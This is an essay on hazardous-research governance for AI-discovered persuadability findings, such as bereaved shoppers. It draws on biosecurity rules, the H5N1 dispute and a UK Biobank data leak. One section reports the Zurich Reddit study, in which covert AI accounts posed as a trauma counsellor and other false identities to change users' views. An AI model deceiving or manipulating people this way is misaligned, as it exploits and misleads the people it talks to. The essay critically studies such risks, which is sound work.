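Some of the cost $K$ falls on the people whom protectors are trying to help. In the company's second experiment, the recommendation raised purchases among bereaved users by 8 percentage points. If it put nobody off, 92 in 100 would have made the same choice without it. Switching it off would protect some of the other 8 but also take a possibly useful service away from everyone in the group. Similarly, most of the very old people in Lei Yu's fake scam didn't engage with it, so a bank that treated every customer of their age as gullible would be wrong about most of them.

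A published finding also affects people who never used the company's assistant. Relatives could cite it to challenge a widow's decisions about her own money, and a lender might treat a recent death in the family as a sign of bad judgement. People who expect these reactions may hide a bereavement or stay silent after a fraud. Shame already keeps some victims from reporting, and when fewer victims complain, it is cheaper for fraudsters to contact everyone.

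Protective measures differ in how much choice they leave the customer. A warning or an AI adviser leaves the decision to the customer, whereas a delayed transfer can stop a bereaved person from paying for a funeral on time. A delay may be justified when the payment is large and hard to recover, but the customer should be able to challenge it. Grief changes with time, so a label a bank attaches in the week of a funeral shouldn't still slow payments three years later.

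The company could avoid much of this by giving every user a setting that turns off recommendations for a few months. Bereaved users could choose it without telling anyone why, and the company wouldn't need to keep a list of them. But the people who most need the setting may be the least likely to look for it, so the company would have to measure who uses it.

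## Applying the tests for hazardous research

The company could estimate the harm and benefit of releasing its finding about bereaved shoppers, but it can't do that carefully for everything its AI system reports. It needs a quicker way to tell which results require caution. Biologists who work on dangerous viruses have had such tests since 2007. Most of the questions in those tests also apply to persuasion, though the tests would need to be reworded.

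### The criteria for dangerous biology

In 2005, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise it on research that terrorists or others might misuse. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that almost any life sciences research could count as dual-use, so the board defined a much smaller category called dual-use research of concern. This category covers research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or technology that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, agriculture, the environment or equipment.

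The word "directly" excludes a lot of research, such as a study of how grief affects concentration, which might help a fraudster but only after someone had worked out how to use it. A list of grieving people with their phone numbers would meet this condition because a fraudster could use it as it is. A persuadability finding could be like either, depending on the form in which the company releases it. The threat must also be to the public, and a fraud that takes £2,000 from each of 50 people is hard to describe that way.

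"Reasonably anticipate" is harder to apply to an automated search than to a biology experiment. A biologist who sets out to change how a virus spreads knows roughly what the experiment might produce, but someone who asks an AI system to find whatever predicts purchases doesn't know whether the findings will concern button colour or grief. The National Academies found that stepping in early is likely to work better than waiting until publication. For the company, that would mean deciding before a search begins whether the system may look for groups defined by bereavement, illness or debt, and who may see the results.

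No US policy on hazardous research covers persuadability findings. The current *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took effect in July and replaced the earlier rules on dual-use research of concern. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If an experiment only might do this, an independent body must review it first. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, except where it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. It leaves publication decisions largely to journals and encourages them to review such papers more strictly.

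One of the seven ways is to make a population more susceptible to the agent. Despite the similarity, a persuadability finding doesn't do this, because it involves no biological agent and identifies susceptible people without making anyone more susceptible. The policy's definition of serious harm to society is more relevant, because it can include an information hazard. Under US policy, therefore, spreading knowledge can count as harmful in itself, at least in biology.

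The policy is too new to judge. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives federal agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, and keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until both are in place. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

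*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a 2012 policy that required extra scrutiny for research that involved one of 15 listed agents and might have one of seven listed effects. A similar list for persuasion might include bereavement, dementia and debt. It would be easy to apply, but it would miss any susceptibility factor that nobody had thought of, and finding those is the main reason to use an AI system. The 2026 policy replaced lists with case-by-case judgements of risk, which avoids this problem but makes the rules vaguer.

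The most useful test for the company is one the board wrote for decisions about publication. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) describes very rare cases in which no benefit could justify publishing. In such a case, the research would give people enough information to create a threat that

- would do substantial harm;
- would endanger a large population;
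- could arise immediately or in the near future;
- would take little or no further information;
- would take only materials that are easy to get;
- would take little expertise or technology; and
- would meet no adequate countermeasures.

In all other cases, the board weighed risks against benefits and could recommend changing a paper's content, publication date or recipients. The board added that a single condition can sometimes be decisive, for example if the possible harm is so great that how soon it could happen hardly matters.

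### The H5N1 dispute

The board developed this test while dealing with two papers on H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By May 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) describes how two teams with US government funding, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, each produced a form of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans in flu research. The results suggested that H5N1 could one day cause a human pandemic. They might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but they might also help someone create one.

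In late 2011, the board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that someone would need to repeat the experiments. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members agreed. The board had no power to stop publication, but both journals held the papers back. *Science* would cooperate only if the government wrote a plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them. Leading flu researchers also paused this kind of work, at first for 60 days and eventually for a year.

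In February 2012, flu and public health experts at a WHO meeting came to the opposite conclusion and called for full publication. They had considered sharing the details only with approved recipients, but saw legal and diplomatic obstacles. Under an international agreement, countries supply flu virus samples and share in the benefits of research on them. Some of those countries might have stopped sending samples if the results had been kept secret.

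The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority also expected the data to help with surveillance and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would be immediately useful to someone who wanted to do harm and probably wouldn't help surveillance soon. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

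The reversal also had a practical reason. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them and no agency wanted the job. This is one member's account, and the official findings give more weight to the new evidence. But the board also wrote that such a mechanism was critically needed, and eight months later NSABB reported that none existed. Researchers could either publish openly or restrict access severely, such as by having the government classify the work. *Nature*'s editors announced that they wouldn't consider redacting key details or limiting access in future.

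Redaction would probably be easier for the company than it was for the H5N1 research. The H5N1 details had to reach laboratories and health authorities around the world, including in countries where the virus was spreading. A program that recognises bereaved users might need to reach only a few banks and charities. But someone would still have to run the arrangement, and the H5N1 case shows how hard it is to find someone to do that once the results exist.

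The 12–6 vote also shows the limits of criteria. The members had read the same papers, questioned the same authors and heard the same classified briefing, and they still disagreed about whether the information was dangerous. A company can use a checklist to find where people disagree, but shouldn't expect it to settle a hard case.

A smaller case from 2013 went more smoothly. Researchers in California discovered a new strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic details because there was no known antidote. Later tests showed that existing antitoxins worked. The National Academies recount the case but don't say how much harm, if any, the precaution prevented. But the researchers held back only one part of their results, for a specific reason that new evidence could remove. A company could likewise withhold the sensitive part of a persuadability finding until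 a bank has tested a defence.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The H5N1 board weighed two uses of the same information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a more general way to do this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether publishing research would give more help to people who want to misuse it than to those trying to stop them.

For attackers, the answer depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put into practice everywhere.

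Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. The least capable can't use the research, and the most capable could have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Almost no attackers fall in this zone for the statement that bereaved people respond more to recommendations, because nearly everyone who could exploit it has already guessed it. By contrast, developing a program that recognises persuadable people took an experiment on 100,000 users, but running it takes only a computer and some of the target's messages. Many fraudsters could run the program but couldn't have developed it. A large retailer with its own shopping assistant could do both, so publication would give it little.

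Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten companies independently develop the same program, and each releases it because one of the others probably will. The program then becomes public, even if all ten would have preferred to keep it private. AI discovery could make this common, since companies with similar records and search systems will tend to find similar patterns.

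Their rule is good for setting a policy that many companies will follow. It is less convincing once the program is public, because a company protects nobody by withholding its own copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They rely on reasoning and examples, without measuring misuse, and deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress. Their main reason is that AI tends to exploit weaknesses in how people deal with one another, which are harder to fix than software bugs.

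### Software flaws and human susceptibilities

When security researchers find a flaw in a web browser, they usually tell the maker privately, give it time to write a patch, and then publish the details. This works well because somebody is responsible for the browser, a patch often takes only weeks to write, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Publication then encourages the remaining users to update and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

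No one can patch bereaved people's trust in recommendations the way a company patches its software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Bereaved people's trust is useful to them in the same way.

The difference matters more as time passes. Suppose that publishing a software flaw leads to 50 frauds in the first month, and that each month's updates protect 80% of the people who are still exposed. The total number of frauds is

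$$50 + 10 + 2 + \dots = \frac{50}{1-0.2} \approx 63.$$

If publishing a finding about a human susceptibility leads to 50 frauds a month and nobody can fix the susceptibility, the total is 600 after a year and 6,000 after ten. A warning might reduce these numbers, but somebody would have to keep repeating it, because new people are bereaved every year.

People can't be patched like software, but companies can often change the systems through which a persuader reaches them. A company can switch off its own recommendations, and a bank can delay a transfer. Such measures are more like changing a building's locks than updating a browser. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace all the locks, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Defences against fraud also tend to be possible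 but expensive, and most are less complete than new locks. The short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested is about as close as research has come to a patch for people. It roughly halved the effect of AI political persuasion.

Private reporting is worth trying when a finding depends on one product. If outside researchers discovered that a company's assistant was unusually persuasive with grieving users, they could tell the company, wait for it to change the assistant, and then publish. But the company would have less incentive to act than a browser maker with a security flaw, because the assistant's persuasiveness makes it money instead of losing it customers. The researchers would need to set a deadline, and perhaps tell a regulator too.

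### The case for special handling

Most of the people a published predictor could harm will never have agreed to take part in the research. The 2,000 bereaved users did accept the assistant's terms of service, though that may not amount to meaningful consent. But a program trained on their conversations would also work on the messages of people who had never used the assistant. Withdrawing their data wouldn't protect those people, because the program doesn't need it until someone uses the program against them. Ordinary research ethics deals poorly with this kind of harm because it concentrates on the participants in a study.

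The knowledge may also stay useful for a long time, because people can't change how trusting they are as easily as they can change a leaked password. This argument is weaker for some findings. Kalla and Broockman found no clear evidence of voters who stayed persuadable from one election to the next, so a finding about voters might be worthless after a year. Grief will probably still make people vulnerable in fifty years, although any particular person may recover within a year.

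An AI system could also report more findings than any expert panel could examine. The NSABB reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, and it spent about five months on the two about H5N1. An AI system could report more than six persuadable groups in an afternoon. If one finding in 1,000 is seriously hazardous, researchers who publish 100 findings a year would on average produce a hazardous one every ten years, while a system that reports 10,000 a year would produce ten every year. Someone would therefore have to set rules in advance about which findings need attention.

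Findings that are harmless individually can also become hazardous in combination. Take the earlier example of a message whose effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a finding explains 2% of the variance, contacting only the tenth of people with the highest predictions gains

$$1.755 \times \sqrt{0.02} \times 3 \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

per person. Ten unrelated findings of the same strength would together explain 20% of the variance and raise the gain to about 2.4 points. Real findings overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a reviewer who looked at the ten separately could reasonably approve every one of them without noticing what they add up to.

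### The case against special handling

The board's strictest test was meant for disasters like the 1918 flu, which killed 40 to 50 million people. A virus spreads by itself once someone releases it, while a fraudster has to keep finding and deceiving new victims. AI makes this easier, but the losses still build up gradually, which gives banks and the police a chance to respond. Mistakenly publishing a persuadability finding would therefore do less damage than mistakenly publishing instructions for a virus, and people could correct some of it. This is a good argument against copying biology's strictest rule, but it doesn't justify having no rule, because many harmful things are less serious than a pandemic.

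Another objection, that exploiters already know much of what researchers would be hiding, applies mainly to broad statements about obvious groups. Swindlers, for example, targeted widows long before anyone ran an experiment on them. The objection doesn't apply to a susceptibility factor that nobody had suspected, or to a program that saves a fraudster the work of finding people. Reviewers who rely on it should check whether the finding was obvious beforehand, because many results seem obvious once someone has read them.

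Secrecy also favours whoever already has the data. If the company says nothing, it can go on using its finding to sell to grieving people, and so can any rival that has discovered the same thing in its own records, while users, charities, regulators and academics remain unaware of it. The organisation that decides whether to publish a persuadability finding may also be the one most likely to exploit it, whereas the H5N1 researchers had no interest in spreading the virus. This is a good reason to publish the general finding, which users and regulators need in order to object. It is not a reason to publish names or scores, because the public can learn that a company exploits grief without learning who is grieving.

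Finally, almost all social science is dual-use. A study of which patients respond to a vaccination reminder also gives a scammer some idea of who responds to text messages. Holtcamp mentions psychology, engineering and public health among the fields with dual-use research. A rule that covered everything an exploiter might find useful would cover most of psychology and all of marketing, and it would delay the studies that protectors need.

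Biology had the same problem and solved it fairly well by narrowing the category. Holtcamp reports that researchers who screened 3,444 progress reports on projects funded by the National Institutes of Health flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. Others screened 734 registration documents for the stricter category of dual-use research of concern. They initially flagged 1.6%, but after a closer look decided that none could readily be used to harm the public. A narrow test for persuadability findings might affect similarly few studies in psychology as a whole, but it would affect a much larger share of research on persuasion, where asking who responds most is routine.

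### Do people overestimate the harm?

Anyone who applies these criteria has to guess how others will react to a finding, and some evidence suggests that people guess too pessimistically. Cory Clark and colleagues published two experiments on this in 2023. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*, 983 people in the first experiment read excerpts from five real studies with potentially controversial results, such as the finding that women early in their careers benefit more from male mentors than from female ones. They also read about an invented study of political intolerance.

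A third of the participants said which of ten responses to each study they would support. Some responses were helpful, such as investing in mentorship programmes, and others were harmful, such as discouraging young women from approaching female mentors. The remaining participants estimated what percentage of American adults would support each response. They correctly expected the helpful responses to be more popular, but underestimated support for them and overestimated support for the harmful ones. Participants who overestimated harm more also tended to favour censoring research more.

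People might have given answers that made them look good, so the second experiment, with 882 participants, added financial incentives. The researchers promised to donate $100 to each cause that a majority supported, and they offered $100 gift cards to the five people with the most accurate estimates. The results were much the same.

These experiments provide little evidence about deliberate misuse. They measured how many ordinary people would support a harmful response, which matters for harmful policies because they usually need many supporters, but one person can commit fraud alone. If 1 person in 1,000 would use a persuadability finding to cheat people, a group of 328 (about a third of the first sample) would have a 72% chance of containing no such person. Even if it did contain one, that person probably wouldn't admit it in a survey. The finding could therefore cause serious harm even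 if the public is kinder than everyone expects.

The results are more relevant to stigma. The company might worry that people who read its finding will treat the bereaved as incompetent, and Clark's work suggests that such worries tend to be exaggerated. But a relative who wants control of a widow's money has a motive that the participants did not. Clark also told the APS that she would like to study whether journal editors and reviewers make the same mistake. Until someone does, the experiments give reviewers a reason to write down who would do what with a finding, rather than rely on a general feeling that it is dangerous.

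### Three outputs of the same research

The company's research could produce three different things. The first is a general statement that recently bereaved users respond more to recommendations. The second is a program that estimates from someone's messages how persuadable they are, and that has proved accurate on new users. The third is a list of the 2,000 bereaved users with a persuadability score for each.

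The table applies the board's conditions to all three, combining expertise and materials in one row. Epstein describes a 2013 US framework for funding H5N1 research, which required that there be no safer way to answer the same scientific question. The last row adapts that requirement. For a persuadability finding, the equivalent question is whether protectors could achieve the same thing with something less dangerous.

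The entries are judgements about this example, and some could change. The predictor is dangerous only to people whose messages an exploiter can obtain, so it would threaten users of a public forum more than people who write only to their friends. The list endangers far fewer people than the predictor, and it becomes less accurate as the people on it recover. It is also the only one of the three that would let the company warn everyone at risk by name.

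| Condition | General statement | Tested predictor | List of scored individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial harm | Little beyond what exploiters can already do | Yes, for each person defrauded | Yes, for each person defrauded |
| Large population at risk | Yes, but each person's risk hardly changes | Yes, anyone whose messages an exploiter can get | No, 2,000 people |
| Harm possible soon | Yes | Yes | Yes, immediately |
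| Little further information needed | No, an exploiter still has to find the people | Partly, an exploiter needs their messages | Yes, if it includes contact details |
| Little skill or equipment needed | Yes | Some, and less with an AI's help | Yes |
| No adequate countermeasures | Partly, since warnings and payment delays help | Partly, but nobody can recall copies | Partly, since the company can warn each person |
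| No safer way to protect people | Yes, this is the safest form | Often no, since a setting open to all users needs no predictor | No, the company can act on the list without releasing it |

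## Choosing what to publish and who gets the rest

A company that decides its predictor is too dangerous to publish can still publish most of what it learned. The finding about bereaved shoppers has at least seven parts, and some of them are far more useful to a scientist checking the research than to a fraudster looking for victims.

| Part | What checking loses without it | What an exploiter loses without it |
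|---|---|---|
| The claim that bereaved users respond more | Everything, since nobody knows there is anything to check | Very little, since most exploiters have guessed it |
| The effect size and its uncertainty | Any way to tell a large effect from a trivial one | A guide to whether selection is worth the trouble |
| The variables that predict persuadability | The chance to see whether the label really means bereavement | Little if they are obvious, a lot if nobody suspected them |
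| The trained predictor | A direct test of its accuracy on new people | A ready-made way to find people |
| The messages | The chance to judge whether the assistant informed people or manipulated them | Little for an ordinary recommendation, more for an unusually effective script |
| The raw conversations | The chance to relabel users and catch errors | Private details, and material for training a predictor |
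| Individual scores | The chance to repeat the analysis person by person | A list of targets |

Readers need only eight numbers to check the effect size. For bereaved users and for everyone else, the company would report how many saw the recommendation, how many did not, and how many in each of those groups bought something. Readers could then recalculate the 5-point gap and its standard error. But they couldn't tell from these numbers that the AI system had tried 5,000 combinations first, or that it had mislabelled 3 in 10 users, so the company should also publish the number of tests and the accuracy of the label. Publishing the full search log is riskier, because it may include other groups that stood out.

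The code that calculates the effects is usually safe to publish, since it contains nothing about who is persuadable. Publishing it also makes it possible to spot mismatches between the code and the manuscript. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* describes a study in which the manuscript's criteria didn't match those in the published analysis code. Finding out whether the mismatch mattered required the raw data, which the researchers gave the journal along with a new analysis. According to the journal's notice, the results were similar in direction, significance and size.

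### From full release to silence

Full release is normal for research on average effects. Hackenburg and colleagues made public all the code and replication materials from their British experiment with 76,977 people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) includes the instructions for its persuasive chatbot. Full release makes research easy to check, but nobody can undo it, so it is a poor choice for a predictor of who is most persuadable while its dangers are still unclear.

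The next option is to publish only aggregate results, such as the eight numbers, but these can still identify people if the groups are small. If a company reports that 41 users in a town are bereaved and that 40 of them are over 25, anyone who knows a young user there who has lost a parent can look for that person in every other table. The usual remedy is to merge or leave out small groups.

For a gated release, the company could send vetted users a copy, let them work on its own computers, or run code they submit and return only the results. The last option is safest, and users can prepare their code using fake records in the same format.

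A company can also delay publication while protectors act. Suppose that publishing a predictor would lead to 50 frauds a month, and that a bank needs three months to build a defence that stops most of them. Waiting would prevent 150 frauds, but if other protectors could use the published predictor to stop 60 a month in the meantime, waiting would do more harm than good. A delay needs a named protector, a specific task and a fixed end date, or it can easily become permanent.

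Releasing nothing is the most restrictive option. It is right for a list of names but usually a bad choice for a whole finding, because nobody outside the company can check the result or object to how the company uses it.

### What went wrong at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, is a good test of gated release. It has given approved researchers access since 2012, and they have used its data in thousands of studies. The data don't include names or addresses, and institutions sign a contract before they get access.

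In April 2026, someone offered the data for sale in China, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). Three listings appeared on sites run by the e-commerce company Alibaba, and at least one seemed to cover all 500,000 people. Accredited organisations had downloaded the data, according to Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba*; nobody had hacked the database. Alibaba removed the listings before anyone bought anything, and UK Biobank suspended the three institutions involved. DW reports that UK Biobank's chief executive called the leak "a clear breach of the contract".

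Vetting was also a problem. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that other listings offered help applying for legitimate access. Someone who wanted a predictor of persuadable people could similarly pose as a fraud-prevention charity or pay a real one to apply.

Careless users may be a bigger problem than dishonest ones. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to the code-sharing site GitHub in the second half of 2025, asking it to remove data that researchers had posted. One exposed dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Removing names doesn't make such records anonymous. Someone who knows a neighbour's birth month and the dates of two operations may be able to find the neighbour's record, and conversations about a death would be even easier to recognise.

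UK Biobank responded by closing its research platform to everyone and limiting the size of the files researchers can take off it. bne IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed* explains that the limit should let results out while keeping most participant data in. UK Biobank also plans to have automated checks on exports around the end of 2026. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases, with stricter checks on researchers and their institutions, more monitoring and tougher penalties. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) shows that the reopening was still under way in December. The breach therefore left honest researchers with lost or restricted access for months.

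A limit on file size wouldn't protect a predictor, which may be far smaller than the records it came from. A simple one with 200 weights would fit in an email. The GPT-4 prediction study came with a public tool, but the company would have to keep its predictor on its own computers and let a bank send in messages for scoring. Even then, the bank could use the scores to train a copy. Limiting the number of requests would help only a little, because a bank with 100,000 customers has a legitimate reason to make 100,000 requests.

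The risk of a leak also grows quickly with the number of users. Suppose that each organisation with a copy has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. With five organisations, the chance of at least one leak within five years is

$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 40\%.$$

With fifty organisations, it is over 99%. Access should therefore go to the few protectors who have shown they need it, and end when they no longer do.

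Even perfect access restrictions can't stop others from rediscovering a finding. If ten other companies have similar records and each has a 5% chance per year of finding and publishing the same predictor, the chance that at least one will do so within a year is about 40%. After that, the restrictions mostly hinder people working on defences. The company should check regularly whether an equally good predictor is already public, and use the time the restrictions provide to test defences.

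### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich experiment shows how a decision not to publish can divide access to a result badly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView without telling its users, moderators or Reddit. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, which users award to comments that change their minds.

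*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' extended abstract, describes three versions of the AI, each assigned to posts at random. A generic version saw only the post. A personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The researchers trained a third version on comments that had already earned deltas. The personalised version earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic one 17% and the specially trained one 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters.

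The inferred traits seem to have added little. The personalised and generic versions differed by 1 point, with a standard error of about 4 points if the groups were about equal in size. The gap between AI and humans is much larger, but it is hard to know how far to trust it. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because the posts had since disappeared, leaving 478. If people who hadn't changed their minds deleted their posts more often, the AI's success rates are too high. The 137 deltas also amount to under 8% of the 1,783 comments. The discrepancy may have arisen because the researchers wrote the abstract before the experiment ended and may have counted follow-up comments differently. A full paper could have cleared this up.

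The users had not consented. Some accounts pretended to be a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder also reports that the researchers' instructions to an AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may go without consent only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, and thinks the study probably couldn't be called low-risk because of the fake trauma counsellor.

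The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plans in 2024. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't legally binding, and the researchers didn't follow it. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

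The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025 and described its attempts to stop publication. The committee had formally warned the lead researcher, but said it had no legal power to prevent publication. It also considered suppressing the study disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks minimal. After a public outcry, the researchers decided on their own not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

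By then, much of the result was already public. The researchers withdrew access to their extended abstract, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* links to a copy that remained online. Reddit also let the moderators release an archive of the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found the AI claimed an identity or experience for itself in 43%. The archive doesn't show which version of the AI wrote each comment, so readers can't use it to check the success rates.

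The claim, the effect sizes and the messages are therefore still available, but the detailed data and methods are not. Anyone who wants to imitate the AI's tactics still has most of what they need, but almost everything needed to check the result is missing. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that probably nobody will ever fully assess whether the result is accurate. People, including Linch, cite it anyway.

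### Unethical research and dangerous results

The moderators objected to how the researchers had obtained their result. They argued that publishing it would reward the researchers and encourage others to experiment on online communities without permission. This is a reasonable argument for deterrence, and it would apply even if no one could misuse the result.

Imagining that every participant had consented helps separate the two kinds of objection. Hackenburg and colleagues ran something close to a consented version of the Zurich study when they compared AI with expert human persuaders. Their participants gave informed consent but didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. People who know they are in a study may behave differently, so the experiment doesn't fully replace a covert one, but it raises none of the moderators' main objections. A program that finds easily persuaded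 people, however, would be just as useful to a fraudster if everyone in its training data had consented.

The two objections also justify withholding different things. A journal can refuse the paper to deter misconduct, since the researchers then get no credit for it, or publish it without the predictor to protect the public.

Refusing publication deters only people who want to publish. If the company had experimented on grieving users without proper consent, a ban on publication would suit it, since nobody else would learn what it had done. Requiring the company to tell those users, delete their data and report the experiment publicly would be better.

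### What journals and ethics boards ask

In 2022, *Nature Human Behaviour* introduced guidance on research that could harm groups of people, including people who took no part in the study. Its publisher, Springer Nature, recognises in its *Editorial Principles and Guidance* that publication can cause harm through stigma or the use of results for unintended purposes. Editors may consult outside experts and may refuse a paper if a substantial risk of harm outweighs the benefits. Authors who study groups defined by characteristics such as age, disease or social position should try to minimise potential misuse.

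An editor could use this guidance to question a paper on bereaved shoppers, but might have to rely on its general principle about harm. The guidance also lists four specific grounds for refusing or changing a paper: assumptions of superiority, threats to a group's rights or dignity, disparaging content, and perspectives that exclude others. A respectful paper that came with a working predictor of who is persuadable might well give the editor none of these grounds.

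The Conversation criticises the guidance because harm, rights and dignity are hard to define, so groups with vested interests could use it to attack findings they dislike. A retailer, for example, could complain that a paper about its shopping assistant stigmatises the bereaved. Editors could reduce this risk by asking more narrowly what the result would let people do that they couldn't do before, who could do it, and which part of the result they would need. Often the answers will justify removing a file rather than rejecting the paper.

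Ethics boards mostly consider the people in the study. The Common Rule is the main set of US rules for federally supported research. Under HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board must weigh the risks to participants and check that researchers protect their privacy. But it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as part of its responsibility. The Justice Department's version still included that sentence in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*.

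A board would have to consider the company's list of scores and the raw conversations, because releasing them would expose the participants. It would probably not consider the predictor's use against other people, although they could far outnumber the participants. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes this gap and adds that boards have no authority over how others use research once it is public.

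Many automated searches may never reach a review board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 count in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". The author checklist for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has an item on risks to participants and board approval, which *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reproduces. Authors can answer "not applicable" if their paper involves no human subjects, and those who only searched old chat logs might think theirs involves none. A private company studying its own users may also fall outside the Common Rule.

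*[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports that peer reviewers have raised ethical problems in security studies that boards had not flagged, partly because boards may not understand the methods. But reviewers usually see a paper after the work is finished, and sometimes after a draft is already online.

Stanford University has tried to fill the gap before research is funded. Its Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, covers risks to society that an ordinary review board leaves out (Stanford HAI, 2024). PRIM&R, an association of research-ethics professionals, notes that researchers must address these risks as a condition of funding, and asks whether all research should work this way. For automated searches, a review before funding could limit what the system may look for. It couldn't assess the findings in advance, so they would need a second review before publication.

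### Releasing the bereavement finding

The company should publish the claim that recently bereaved users of its assistant respond more to recommendations. The claim gives swindlers almost nothing new, and users and regulators need it. The company should first switch off these recommendations or let users do so, which should take days. It should commit to publishing within 90 days so that it can't keep profiting from the finding while keeping it secret. A longer delay would make sense if the susceptibility factor were previously unsuspected and a bank were already testing a defence.

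The company should also publish the effect size, using the second month's estimate of 5 points, with its margin of error, the eight numbers for each month, the analysis code and the number of tests. A fraudster would learn little from a gain of this size in purchases about who would hand over their savings. If the experiment had measured money transfers and found a gap of 30 points, the exact figure might attract fraudsters. The company could then publish a broad range and give the exact figure to banks.

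The company should publish the recommendation's wording and the instructions that produced it, because readers need them to judge whether the assistant helped people or exploited their grief. Everyone in the treatment group received the same kind of recommendation, so the text wasn't tailored to bereaved people. The company should withhold the wording if it proves unusually effective on grieving people and would be easy to reuse in a scam.

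A general description of the predictive variables is enough. The company can say that its system inferred bereavement from what people wrote and report how often it was right, without listing every cue. Outside reviewers should see the full list under a confidentiality agreement. The company may as well publish cues as obvious as the word "funeral", but it has a much stronger reason to keep cues private if they reveal a bereavement that someone has never mentioned.

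The company should not release the trained predictor, even with restricted access, because no organisation that protects people has shown that it needs it. Letting any user pause recommendations doesn't require a predictor, and neither does warning every bank customer. The decision should change if a randomised trial shows that a bank prevents substantially more fraud with the predictor than with the best measure it can offer everyone. The bank could then send messages to the company for scoring, provided that its customers agree, the arrangement is temporary and every request is recorded. Somebody would have to agree to run this arrangement, as the H5N1 dispute showed.

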